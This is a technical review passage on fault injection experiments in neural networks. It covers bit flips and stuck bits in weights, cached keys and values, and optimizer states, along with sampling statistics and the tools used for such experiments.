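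These models suit the hardware they were designed for, but they are a poor guide to the effect of a stuck bit in a float32 weight. Setting a weight to 0 has about the same effect as clearing its bit 29, which had little effect on the LeNet-5. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.5, setting a weight to twice the maximum gives 1.0, whereas bit 30 stuck at 1 would turn a weight of 0.05 into 1.7 × 10³⁷. Tolerating a large share of "stuck-at-0 weights" therefore shows only that a network withstands the milder faults.

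## Software experiments on the parameters of trained networks

Researchers can calculate the error in a faulty weight, but they have to run the network to find out whether its answers change. They have done millions of such runs, nearly all by the same procedure. In float32 networks, usually no more than a few percent of random faults do harm, and faults in one bit position cause most of it.

### The injection loop

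Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the standard experiment. The experimenter first runs the trained network without faults on a fixed set of inputs and keeps the outputs, which engineers call the golden predictions. A fault list then sets out what to change. Each entry gives a layer, a weight in that layer, a bit of the weight and, for a stuck-at fault, the value at which the bit sticks. The program takes the entries one at a time:

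```
golden = run(network, inputs)

for fault in fault_list:
    original = read(network, fault.weight)
    write(network, fault.weight, change_bit(original, fault))
    faulty = run(network, inputs)
    log(fault, compare(faulty, golden))
    write(network, fault.weight, original)
```

The last line restores the network so that each fault acts alone. The program has to keep a copy because a stuck bit overwrites the old value.

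The results depend heavily on how the faulty output is compared with the fault-free one. For image classifiers, Ruospo and colleagues call a fault masked if the output is identical, safe if the confidence in the top class moves by less than 5%, and unsafe if it moves further or the top class changes. Some unsafe faults therefore leave the answer correct. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, in *Fault Injection for TensorFlow Applications*, count only faults that produce a wrong class, and for a network that steers a car they use four thresholds of steering error, from 15 to 120 degrees. In a comparison with golden predictions, every difference also counts as damage, so Qutub and colleagues count a fault as silent corruption even when it corrects one of the network's own mistakes.

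### What the tools can alter

A tool can simply overwrite weights, because they exist before the network runs, but it has to intercept layer outputs, which exist only during the run. PyTorchFI, an injector for the PyTorch library, intercepts them with hooks, functions that PyTorch calls as soon as a layer has produced its output. Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023) extended PyTorchFI into PyTorchALFI, a tool for large test campaigns, in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*.

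*Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (Beyer, Morozov and colleagues, 2020) presents InjectTF and InjectTF2, two tools for Google's TensorFlow library that change only computed values. Narayanan and colleagues built two other injectors for the library, and the second, TensorFI 2, can also change the parameters.

| Tool | Parameters | Computed values | Changes on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFI | None | Outputs of single operations | Flip, zero, random value |
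| TensorFI 2 | Weights and biases | Outputs of layers | Flips, zeros, random values |
| InjectTF | None | Outputs of single operations | Flip, zero, random value |
| InjectTF2 | None | Outputs of layers | Flip |
| PyTorchALFI | Weights | Outputs of layers | Flips, random values |

Narayanan and colleagues call the weights and biases "layer states", although they are parameters and not state variables.

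None of the five tools offers a separate stuck-at fault. To imitate one in a weight, the experimenter leaves a bit flip in place. PyTorchALFI can keep a weight fault for one image, a batch or a whole data set, and it logs the direction of every flip. Since an unmasked stuck bit in a weight is equivalent to a flip, the log contains the results for both stuck-at-0 and stuck-at-1 faults. The tool also saves its fault list, so an experimenter can apply the same faults to a network with and without protection.

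Fault injection tools choose "random" locations in different ways. In its single-fault mode, TensorFI 2 picks a layer at random and then a value within it, so a weight in a small layer is more likely to be selected than one in a large layer. A particle strike is no more likely to hit a weight in a small layer. PyTorchALFI can choose layers in proportion to their size. These differences may partly explain why published comparisons disagree. Narayanan and colleagues found flips in layer outputs more harmful than flips in parameters, while Qutub and colleagues found weight flips about twice as likely to corrupt an image. The two groups also tested different networks on different tasks.

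### How many faults to inject

Ruospo and colleagues used a version of LeNet with about 3.3 million weights, many more than the LeNet-5 described earlier. Each weight has 32 bits, and each bit can be stuck at 0 or 1, which makes about 210 million possible faults. Processing one image took 47 milliseconds, so testing every fault in turn on only 37 images would have taken more than 11 years.

Experimenters therefore draw a random sample. Suppose that N faults are possible and a fraction p of them do harm. If the program injects n different faults chosen at random, the harmful fraction it measures has a standard error of

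√( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

The first factor is the usual one for an opinion poll. The second shrinks the error as the sample approaches the whole population, and reaches zero when n = N. Multiplying the standard error by t, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence, gives the margin of error e. Solving for n then gives

n = N / ( 1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)) )

Nobody knows p beforehand, so experimenters usually set it to 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample. For a margin of 1%, the quantity t²p(1 − p)/e² is then 9,604, and the formula becomes

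n = N / ( 1 + (N − 1)/9,604 )

The first layer of this LeNet has 2,400 weights and N = 153,600 possible faults, so n is 9,039. The largest layer has over 205 million possible faults and needs 9,604 injections, the maximum for a layer of any size. All four layers together need 37,684 injections, which take about 18 hours of computing.

The n in the formula is the number of distinct faults, which can be much smaller than the number of runs. In each configuration of TensorFI 2, Narayanan and colleagues altered the parameters 1,000 times and ran each altered network on 10 inputs. They describe this as 10,000 injections, but the 10 runs of each altered network are not independent trials. Their error bars reach 3.09 percentage points, about what 1,000 independent trials would give.

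The margin also doesn't account for the choice of inputs. Ruospo and colleagues tested the object detector YOLO on seven images, and faults in the first layer were unsafe about 10% more often for one of them, a crowded picture of horses. A faulty network reported only a single sheep in that picture. Seven images are too few to show how common such pictures are.

### Small layers and rare bits

A sample of faults large enough to assess a whole network can still be far too small to assess its parts. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues checked this in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* by also injecting every possible stuck-at fault into the weights of two image classifiers. This took 17 million faults and 37 days for ResNet-20, and 141 million faults and 54 days for MobileNetV2.

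For a 1% margin at 99% confidence, the formula asks for 16,625 faults in ResNet-20 as a whole. Only 27 of them fall in the first layer. With 27 faults, the worst-case margin for that layer is about 25 percentage points. The study compared four ways of drawing the sample:

| Sampling plan for ResNet-20 | Faults injected | Average error margin per layer |
|---|---|---|
| One sample for the network | 16,625 | 1.57% |
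| One sample for each layer | 307,650 | 0.19% |
| One for each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 0.06% |
| As above, with p estimated from the weights | 207,837 | 0.08% |

The last plan replaces p = 0.5 with a value based on how much a flip in each bit position changes the stored weights on average. If a flip hardly changes the weights, p is close to 0 and the formula gives very few injections. This removes about 96% of the runs, but it partly assumes that the harm from a flip depends on how much it changes the weights. If flips in one position did more harm than the change in the weights suggests, that position would get too few runs to show it. The exhaustive tests revealed no such problem in these two networks.

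The single sample gave a poor result because 27 draws are too few to describe a layer. The study instead attributes the result to the formula's assumption that every fault is equally likely to do harm. That explanation seems roundabout, since a random sample estimates the overall harmful share correctly even when the faults differ greatly.

Rare harmful faults are even harder to estimate by random sampling. If 9,604 randomly chosen faults in a layer are all harmless, the share of harmful faults in that layer could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. In the largest layer of the LeNet above, that would be about 64,000 harmful faults.

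Even an accurate average failure rate does not show which bit positions cause the failures. If a float32 network failed whenever bit 30 of a weight flipped and never otherwise, its average failure rate over random flips would be 1 in 32, or 3.1%. Another network could have the same average by failing for 3.1% of the flips in every bit position. Protecting bit 30 of each weight would prevent all the failures in the first network but few in the second.

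Real float32 networks are much closer to the first case. Gräfe and colleagues report that flipping a single bit in the weights of the classifier VGG-16 gave an error rate of 11.8% when flips were limited to the eight exponent bits. If the other 24 bits are harmless, the rate over all 32 bits is a quarter of that, just under 3%. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter states which bits could be flipped.

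Average squared error is more misleading than failure rates. Bacellar and colleagues give a general formula for the expected squared error of float weights under independent bit flips. For a weight of 0.05 and a bit error rate of one in a million, the expected squared error is about 3 × 10⁶⁸, nearly all of it from flips of bit 30, although the weight stays intact 99.997% of the time.

### LeNet in 2020

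In *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability depending on their Data Representation* (2020), Ruospo, Bosio and colleagues ran an early and fairly typical experiment on permanent faults, using the LeNet with 3.3 million weights and 2,023 images of handwritten digits. Their fault list contains stuck-at-0 and stuck-at-1 faults, but their program inverts the chosen bit whatever the polarity. The experiment therefore tests bit flips that each last for the whole set of images. Stuck-at faults of random polarity would have done harm about half as often.

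All the unsafe outcomes came from the exponent bits. Convolutional layers, which slide small sets of weights across the image, were about twice as sensitive as fully connected layers, which give every input its own weight. The average share of faults with unsafe outcomes was 0.0137 and 0.0139 for the two convolutional layers and 0.0071 and 0.0063 for the two fully connected ones. The table labels these figures as percentages, but they are probably fractions. If they were percentages, 0.0137% of the 9,039 faults in the first layer would be about one fault, whereas 1.37% makes more sense in a network where one bit in 32 is dangerous. If they are fractions, the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference between the two kinds of layer.

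The study suggests that faults in early layers corrupt the features that all later layers depend on. Weight reuse may also contribute, since a convolutional weight is applied at many positions in the image and a fully connected weight only once. The size of the gap is uncertain. The 2025 article, which used the same layer sizes but 37 images, puts it at about 50%. In YOLO, only the first convolutional layer was clearly more vulnerable than the rest. Ruospo and colleagues conclude that every network needs its own analysis, and that even updating the weights could change the result.

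The 2020 study also tested five fixed-point formats, in which a set number of bits represents the whole-number part of a weight. All the weights lay between −0.6 and 0.6, so most of these integer bits were unnecessary. They were also dangerous, because flipping one of the 15 integer bits in the 32-bit format changes a weight by between 1 and 16,384.

| Weight format | Integer bits | Unsafe share, first layer |
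|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | – | 0.0137 |
| 32-bit fixed-point | 15 | 0.1617 |
| 18-bit fixed-point | 1 | 0.0011 |
| 16-bit fixed-point | 7 | 0.1126 |
| 10-bit fixed-point | 1 | 0.0023 |
| 6-bit fixed-point | 1 | 0.0070 |

The number of integer bits clearly matters more than the total number of bits. The 10-bit format was about six times safer than float32 per injected fault, and lost no accuracy when there were no faults. Ten-bit weights also occupy less than a third of the memory of float32 weights, so they would suffer fewer faults at the same bit error rate, an advantage the table doesn't show. The 6-bit format lost about 3% of its accuracy even without faults.

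### One image or a whole video

Qutub and colleagues compared bit flips that lasted for one image with stuck-at faults that lasted for a whole video. They tested the flips on three object detectors (YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN), using 1,000 images from each data set. They counted an image as corrupted if the number of false or missed objects changed and no infinity or NaN appeared, which would have revealed the fault.

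Weight flips corrupted the detections in 1.5% to 4.2% of the images, depending on the detector and data set. In those images, YOLOv3 gained between 59 and 198 false objects on average and lost more than a fifth of its correct detections. Faster R-CNN gained no false objects on average but lost 10% to 30% of its correct detections.

Average precision, the usual score for object detectors, was a poor measure of how many images the faults affected. It pools the objects from all the images and gives more weight to confident detections. For YOLOv3 on the Kitti driving images, it fell from 89.4% to 34.4% even though the faults corrupted the detections in only about 3% of the images, because each of those images added dozens of confident false objects. For Faster R-CNN, the score changed by less than one point, although up to 1.8% of images silently lost objects.

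To test lasting faults, the researchers ran YOLOv3 on a driving video of 126 frames, about four seconds long. They injected 1,000 faults into weights and 1,000 into layer outputs, and kept each fault in place for the whole video. Because a car's software would normally ignore an object that appears for a single frame, they used a simple tracker that accepted a false object only if it appeared in about 10 of 15 frames.

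Persistent ghost objects resulted from 3% of the weight faults and 1.8% of the output faults. A stuck-at-1 fault in the top exponent bit of a weight produced ghosts in 96% of cases, and these ghosts covered over 81% of the image on average.

To save time, the researchers injected only stuck-at-1 faults in exponent bits and then rescaled the results to all 32 bit positions. Since 96% divided by 32 is 3%, the published figure for weights seems to apply to stuck-at-1 faults alone. If stuck-at-0 faults are harmless, as the brief flips from 1 to 0 were, an equal mix of the two fault types would lower the figure to about 1.5%.

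A lasting fault in the weights was about as likely to do harm as a brief one, but the harm went on for longer, which is much worse for a moving car. The harm lasted longer because of the chosen fault duration, not because of the stuck-at model, since a bit flip in main memory could have lasted just as long.

### Many wrong weights at once

Greco, Cena and colleagues (2025), in *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model*, studied much heavier damage. They flipped bits in 10% of the weights, the biases or both, in every layer of a network that detects anomalies in data from an electrical power system. They want to use such networks on satellites.

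The harm began at around bit 20 and peaked at bit 25, but most of the fatal failures came from bit 30. The peak doesn't make bit 25 more dangerous than bit 30, because fatal failures were counted separately. After a flip in bit 25, the network probably still gives an answer, which can be counted as wrong, whereas a flip in bit 30 tends to produce infinity or NaN. Flips in biases had little effect.

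Setting many weights to zero also did considerable damage, although zeroing one weight had hardly mattered in the single-fault experiments. Performance began to fall once faults were injected into about 0.8% of the values. The rule that shrinking a weight is harmless applies only to isolated faults, because a network has a limited number of spare weights.

Bacellar and colleagues (2026) looked for features that generally make networks more robust to random bit flips. According to their formulas, networks are more robust when they have fewer bits per weight, fewer connections, fewer layers and functions that limit the size of each output. Tests on benchmark tasks for small devices supported this. The most robust networks had no numerical weights at all and used tables of stored 0s and 1s. In such a table, a flipped entry matters only for inputs that look up that entry, and the resulting output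 is wrong by one bit. Nobody has yet shown that these tables can replace a large language model or image network.

### Language models

Exhaustive tests are infeasible for language models. A bfloat16 model with a billion parameters has 32 billion possible stuck-at faults. Testing them all at the pace of the ResNet-20 experiment would take nearly 190 years, and each run of a language model takes much longer.

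Sampling still works, because the required sample never exceeds 9,604 faults. Ko and colleagues tested a Llama model of about this size and found one collapse for every 15 flips of the top exponent bit. A random flip in a bfloat16 number hits that bit one time in 16, so roughly one random flip in 240 would cause a collapse. A sample of 9,604 flips would therefore produce about 40 collapses, or 0.4%. The rate for weights alone may be different, because their flips also fell in layer outputs.

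An average of 0.4% sounds reassuring, but it again describes one dangerous bit position and 15 fairly safe ones.

A language model's outputs are also harder to compare than an image classifier's. Each word depends partly on the words before it, so one changed word can alter everything that follows. The new text may be nonsense or just as good as the golden text. Questions with fixed answers avoid this problem, but they can miss damage that appears only in longer text.

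### Random bits and the worst bit

Quantized networks generally tolerate random flips well because no integer weight can become enormous, but the worst single flip can still do serious damage. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei flipped each of the about 47,000 bits in the compiled file of a small digit classifier, one at a time, and ran each version on an AMD-Xilinx accelerator. Some flips froze the accelerator so completely that a second computer had to reset it.

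Between a fifth and a quarter of the bits caused a crash, a lock-up or a serious loss of accuracy. For a common file format on ordinary processors, the share was about two fifths. These shares are unlikely to hold for larger models, because the file contained instructions and settings as well as weights, and at 5.8 kilobytes it had room for very few weights. In a model with millions of weights, the instructions would be a tiny part of the total.

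They found that a bit flip in a scale factor could reduce the network to random guessing. This finding does carry over to larger models, because almost every quantized network has scale factors.

Random testing would hardly detect the effect of flips in the scale or zero-point. In the earlier example of a layer with 10,000 INT8 weights, a sample of 9,604 flips would include about five of these. Even if all five ruined the network, they would add only 0.05% to the average, well below the 1% margin of error.

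A quantized network can therefore be robust to bit flips on average and still have a single bit whose flip ruins its accuracy. For natural faults, the average is more useful than the worst case, provided the sample covers the scale factors and instructions as well as the weights. The average is irrelevant if an attacker can choose which bit to flip. Gongye and Fei cite earlier work in which a few carefully chosen flips in the weights alone also reduced quantized networks to random guessing.

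### Faults that a changed weight cannot represent

Ruospo and colleagues give several reasons for injecting faults into weights. Weights stay in memory for a long time, so errors can accumulate, cheap devices may have no ECC, and radiation tests produce multiple errors, which ECC cannot correct. The last reason is an argument against changing one bit at a time, because an error that gets past the usual ECC involves at least two wrong bits in the same memory word, and the standard loop never tests that combination.

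Random masks produce several wrong bits but scatter them, whereas a failing memory row would concentrate them. Ruospo and colleagues warn that the number of possible patterns is practically infinite and that there is no statistical rule for choosing which ones to sample, so the results may be far too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Faults in the arithmetic are a bigger omission. Greco and colleagues consider bit flips a reasonable model of faults in main memory but a less realistic one for computing cores and control logic. The CLASSES tool is meant to narrow this gap by recording the error patterns that faults cause on a graphics processor and injecting them in software. The patterns depend on the chip and how it schedules the work, so they may not suit another machine. The software library can also matter, because PyTorch and TensorFlow round some operations differently.

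Software injection on an ordinary computer can measure what share of faults do harm, but not how often faults happen, which has to come from the hardware. The road-vehicle safety standard that Narayanan and colleagues cite allows at most 10 failures per billion hours at its strictest level. If 3% of weight faults do harm, a system could meet that limit only if fewer than about 330 unprotected weight faults occurred per billion hours, even if nothing else in it failed.

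## Experiments on values that are rewritten during use or training

An unmasked stuck bit has the same effect as a bit flip only until the machine rewrites the value. Rewriting removes the flip but leaves the bit stuck. If the machine calculated the new value from the old one, however, some of the flip's error survives.

Nearly all the experiments on such values use flips. For stuck bits, a calculation often has to take the place of a measurement.

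### A decaying state

Suppose a recurrent state h follows the rule h = 0.9h, receives no input and has already decayed to 0. The machine stores it as a fixed-point number, in which each bit has a constant worth (4, 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on). Then the bit worth 1 either flips once or sticks at 1:

| Step | h after a flip | h with the bit stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.71 |
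| 7 | 0.478 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.430 | 1.91 |
| 44 | 0.0097 | 1.72 |

The flip adds 1 to h, and every later step multiplies the error by 0.9. After n steps the error is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 0.01 at n = 44, because ln 0.01 / ln 0.9 ≈ 43.7.

Whenever the rule gives a result below 1, the stuck bit adds 1 to it, so h never falls below 1. It jumps back to about 1.9 every seventh step and stays between 1 and 2 forever, with an average of 1.43. The range depends on the starting value. From 3, h would stay between 3 and 4, because the next value, 2.7, has a 0 in the faulty position and becomes 3.7. A bit stuck at 0 would do no harm here, since the correct h already has a 0 in that position.

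The error from the flip fades only because the factor is below 1. In a running total, where the factor is exactly 1, the error would never fade, even though the machine rewrites the total at every step. If the new value doesn't depend on the old one, a single write removes the error.

In float32 the fading can take much longer. If the top exponent bit of h = 0.05 flips, h becomes 1.7 × 10³⁷ and needs 858 steps to fall below 0.01. If that bit is instead stuck at 1, h shrinks in the same way for about 800 steps until it drops below 2. The stuck bit then makes every exponent bit 1, so h becomes NaN and stays NaN.

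### Recurrent states

Real recurrent networks decide for themselves how fast to forget. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, the new state is

h_new = (1 − z) × h_old + z × c

where c is a candidate value between −1 and 1, and z, between 0 and 1, is a gate that the network calculates from the input and the old state. An error in h_old shrinks by a factor of 1 − z, so it lasts longest in the units that the network uses for long-term memory. It also disturbs z and c. An enormous error will usually push z all the way to 0 or 1. If z is 1, the next write erases the error, and if z is 0, the write keeps it in full.

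Few experiments have tested faults in values that are rewritten during use or training. In *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance*, Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues (2020) extended the fault-injection tool Ares to alter hidden states, as well as weights, layer outputs and gradients during training, but they report results only for weights. One of their six networks, a GRU that recognizes spoken digits, tolerated clearly higher bit error rates when its integer weights had a separate sign bit instead of two's complement. With a separate sign bit, a sign flip turns x into −x, which is a small change when x is small, whereas in two's complement it shifts x by half the range. A separate sign bit should therefore also help a fixed-point hidden state that is usually close to zero.

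### Spiking neurons

A spiking neuron has a membrane potential, which rises and falls with incoming pulses. When it reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires a pulse of its own and the potential resets. *SpikeFI* uses a neuron model in which the potential at time t is

u(t) = Σ ωᵢ (ε ∗ Sᵢ)(t) + (η ∗ S_out)(t) + u_rest

Here Sᵢ is the train of pulses arriving at input i, and ωᵢ is the weight of that connection, or synapse. ε gives the effect of one incoming pulse over time, and ∗ (convolution) adds up the effects of all the pulses so far. η lowers the potential after the neuron has fired, and u_rest is the resting level. The effect of an incoming pulse is proportional to (s/τ)e^(1 − s/τ), where s is the time since the pulse and τ is a time constant. It peaks at s = τ and falls below 1% of the peak by s = 8τ, so one spurious pulse disturbs the next neuron for about that long, unless it makes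 that neuron fire.

*SpikeFI* offers ten faults:

| Fault | What the tool changes |
|---|---|
| Dead neuron | It never fires |
| Saturated neuron | It fires at every time step, even without input |
| Stuck-at-x neuron | Its output is the constant x |
| Integration fault | It multiplies τ by a factor ρ |
| Refractory fault | It multiplies the time constant of η by ρ |
| Threshold fault | It multiplies θ by ρ |
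| Dead synapse | The weight is 0 |
| Saturated synapse | The weight takes an extreme value, such as the highest or lowest in the trained network |
| Perturbed synapse | It multiplies the weight by ρ |
| Bit-flipped synapse | One or more bits of the stored weight flip |

In this list, "stuck-at" refers to a neuron's whole output, with x = 0 giving a dead neuron and x = 1 a saturated one. The tool can make faults permanent or limit them to a number of clock cycles, so even a "stuck" neuron can recover. A higher threshold θ makes the neuron harder to fire and, because η is proportional to θ, also makes it take longer to recover after firing.

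None of the ten flips a bit of the potential itself. Such a flip would be hard to represent in the neuron model, because its formula calculates the potential from past pulses and doesn't update a stored number. In a digital chip that does store the potential, a bit could flip. The error would leak away or disappear at the next reset, but the neuron might already have sent a false pulse to the next layer. A stuck high-order bit could hold the potential above the threshold and saturate the neuron.

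### Normalization statistics

Normalization layers rescale a vector to a standard size, and many language models do this by dividing it by its root mean square. The root mean square is recalculated for every token, so an error in it is soon overwritten, but the error affects every value in the vector. For example, if a fault changes one of 4,096 values of magnitude 1 to 10,000, the root mean square rises from 1 to about 156, and the layer shrinks the other 4,095 values to a magnitude of 0.0064.

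The effect of bit flips on normalization depends on the network. *CREATE* (2026) flipped bits in the layer outputs of a system that acts in an environment, using one model as a planner and another as a controller. The errors strongly skewed the planner's normalized values, while the controller's normalized values kept a moderate spread. The flips changed the values used to compute the normalization statistic, not the stored statistic.

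Batch normalization, which is common in image networks, keeps longer-lived statistics, which are running averages of the mean and variance during training. By default, PyTorch updates each average to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new measurement. This is the decaying state described above with an input added, so if a flip changes an average by 1, the error again takes 44 batches to fall below 0.01. When training ends, the averages stop changing and in effect become parameters, so the error from a flip shortly before the end would stay in the finished network.

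### Cached keys and values

A language model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token in each attention layer, in what is called the KV cache. To produce the next token, the model compares a new query vector with all the keys and uses the result to take a weighted average of the values. The cache grows with every token, but the model writes each entry only once and reads it at every later step. A bit flip in an entry therefore affects every later step, as a flip in a weight would, until the system discards the entry.

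*Not All Errors Are Equal* compares faults in three stages of inference: the pass over the prompt, which fills the cache; the generation of the first output token; and the generation of later tokens. Faults in the first two stages did more harm than faults in the third. An error in the first stage damages the stored context, which the model uses to generate every output token.

Some cache entries stay in memory after a conversation ends. Many companies put the same instructions in front of every request, and serving software can keep a single copy of the instructions' keys and values for all users. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) treats flips in these shared blocks as a separate threat, because the damage reaches only requests with that prompt but builds up for as long as the block stays in memory. Two earlier studies it discusses, CacheTrap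 and Kelle, did not look at shared blocks. CacheTrap flipped single bits in one request's cache, and Kelle examined memory cells that lose their charge.

A bit flip can change a model's answer without making it wrong. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) flipped either the top fraction bit or the sign bit of a value in a shared block of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and measured the share of changed answers that went from correct to wrong. The share was about 2% for short programs and about 60% for trivia questions. The choice of bit made almost no difference to these shares, although a sign flip changes a value at least four times as much. The shares don't show how many answers each flip changed. The harm fell on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong even without a flip, and a small change seems to be enough to make those answers wrong.

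These experiments don't cover stuck cells. Serving software reuses the same memory for successive blocks, so a stuck cell could damage one value in each of many unrelated conversations.

### Optimizer averages

AdamW, the optimizer in both of the detailed training studies below, keeps two averages for every parameter θ. With g as the current gradient, it calculates

- m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
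- θ = θ − η( m/(√v + ε) + λθ )

leaving out a correction that matters only in the first steps. Here η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant and λ sets a slow decay of the weights. An error in m shrinks by β₁ at each step and an error in v by β₂. With the usual β₁ = 0.9, an error in m falls to 1% in 44 steps. In v it takes 90 steps if β₂ is 0.95 and 4,603 steps if β₂ is 0.999, and both settings are in use.

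The averages respond to flips quite differently from weights. Suppose v is 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to gradients of about 10⁻⁵:

- If the top exponent bit flips, v becomes 3.4 × 10²⁸, and the optimizer practically stops changing that one weight. With β₂ = 0.999, v needs about 89,000 steps to come back down. A network can normally live with one frozen weight.
- If a high exponent bit flips from 1 to 0, v almost vanishes. The next write adds 0.001g², so the update to that weight is at first about 32 times too large. That is still a small step at ordinary learning rates.
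- If the sign bit flips, v becomes negative, the square root gives NaN, and the next forward pass spreads the NaN through the network.

So the sign bit, which is among the safer bits of a weight, is probably the most dangerous one in v.

### Flips during the training of language models

*Exploring and mitigating failure behavior of large language model training workloads in HPC systems* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest injection campaign, which injected transient faults into the forward pass, the gradients and the optimizer states. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) compares five studies of faults in language models, and only the study by Yu and colleagues altered optimizer states. *LLM-PRISM* lists that campaign at more than 300,000 runs and over 5,000 hours of computing. This is about a minute per run, which is long enough to see a crash or a sudden jump in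 the loss but too short to show whether a model recovers over thousands of steps.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, ran fewer but longer experiments. They trained small Llama-type models in bfloat16 on one graphics processor and flipped bits in the inputs of its matrix-multiply instructions, restoring the original bits after each instruction. The same bit kept failing in the same part of the chip, which made the fault intermittent, a type between a single flip and a stuck bit.

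The first test covered every bit position over 1,000 training steps of a model with 60 million parameters, and faults occurred in one step out of ten. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had no noticeable effect. Exponent flips that change a value by a factor of 256 or 65,536 raised the loss, and flips with larger factors led to NaN.

The effect of a fault depended almost as much on the stage of the calculation as on which bit it changed. Training runs each batch forward to get the loss and then backward to get the gradients. Faults in the forward pass caused at most brief spikes in the loss, and almost all the lasting increases came from faults in the backward pass. In those cases, the overall size of the gradient, normally about 2, reached values between 100 and 10¹⁹.

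Next they varied how often a harmful backward fault occurred:

| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

When faults are rare, training repairs most of the damage between them. A fault at every step leaves no time for repair, and is the closest thing in the experiment to a stuck bit in the arithmetic. At a loss of 4.30, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 74 equally likely tokens, compared with about 1,600 at a loss of 7.38.

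Errors that made v infinite did not fade. Most training runs use gradient clipping, which scales the whole gradient down when its overall size exceeds a limit. With clipping switched off, a single corrupted gradient drove v to infinity. Since 0.999 times infinity is still infinity, v could not recover, the updates became zero, and training stalled.

If the overall size of the gradient overflows to infinity, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by zero, and the optimizer then moves every weight according to the old average m alone. When thousands of processors pool their gradients, one faulty processor could therefore erase the contributions of all the others to that step, though Altenbernd and colleagues did not test this.

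Finally, they trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps that lasted one to five steps. The faults were in the two most sensitive backward calculations. The loss of the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, rose from 3.26 to 3.34, and the losses of the two smaller models rose slightly more. This set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault.

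When the program detected a suspicious update and repeated the step, the loss stayed at its normal level. But the repeat ran with the fault switched off. A real stuck bit would still be there, so repeating the step would help only if it ran on a part of the chip without the fault.

### Errors that fade and errors that persist

The loss can jump sharply without lasting harm, so Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, measured both the largest rise in loss during a run and the difference left at the end. They trained two models of about 130 million parameters for roughly 800 and 950 steps. In about 1% of the steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values in the output of one component.

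In the forward pass, errors in the attention values and in the layers after attention caused the largest jumps, but these mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys caused only small jumps but left the largest differences at the end. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the softmax function, which turns the comparisons between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1. Softmax keeps even a huge error from producing a huge output, so the loss hardly moves, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens and learns from the result.

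The faults continued throughout each run, so the final difference could include errors from the last few steps. Errors in the queries and keys still left a difference in a further test with one-tenth as many faulty steps, about one per run, which largely removes this concern.

The difference is small, however. Xia and colleagues compared it with the largest gap between fault-free runs, which was below 0.0005. In the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, the loss varied by 0.006 between fault-free runs, more than ten times as much. This may be why they saw almost no lasting effect from faults in the forward pass.

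Xia and colleagues also found the backward pass sensitive to bit flips nearly everywhere. Gradients are tiny, so their exponent fields contain more 0s, and more of the flips increase their magnitude. To reduce this problem, they multiply the loss, and therefore every gradient, by 2¹⁵, then divide the gradients by the same factor before the update. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent field 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the field is 01111010, and the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536. The top bit is still 0, so the flip that enlarges the gradient most remains possible.

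They tested their protections separately on a Llama model with a billion parameters, corrupting 10 values at a time. Without protection, the final loss was 0.0172 too high. Checking only the queries and keys reduced this excess to 0.0169, and scaling only the gradients reduced it to 0.0003. Most of the lasting damage in this test evidently came from the backward pass, although queries and keys may be the worst place for an error in the forward pass. With 100,000 corrupted values at a time, unprotected training diverged.

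The same comparison included *ATTNChecker* (2024), which corrects extreme values in attention. Its developers had tested it by inserting infinities, NaNs and nearly infinite numbers while fine-tuning four older language models. In the Llama test, it cut the largest jump in loss from 0.123 to 0.037 but did not lower the final loss, so judging it only by spikes in loss would have made it look successful.

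### Stuck bits in optimizer memory

Xia and colleagues did not inject faults into parameters, optimizer states or stored data, arguing that error-correcting codes make lasting storage faults easier to detect. That argument is reasonable for a single stuck cell in protected memory, but not for unprotected memory or for several bad bits in one word.

The other studies also didn't test the effect of holding a bit of m or v at a fixed value. Yu and colleagues altered optimizer states, but only with transient faults. Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent faults, but in weights, inputs and gradients. In experiments on real defective machines, researchers can't choose which value a fault hits.

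The AdamW formulas suggest that a sign bit of v stuck at 1 turns the weight into NaN almost immediately, while one stuck at 0 has no effect. If the top exponent bit of v sticks at 1, v becomes very large and the weight freezes at first, then becomes NaN once v has decayed below 2. If v was 10⁻¹⁰ before the fault, this takes about 1,300 steps with β₂ = 0.95, or 65,000 with β₂ = 0.999. Both stuck-at-1 faults would therefore eventually be hard to miss.

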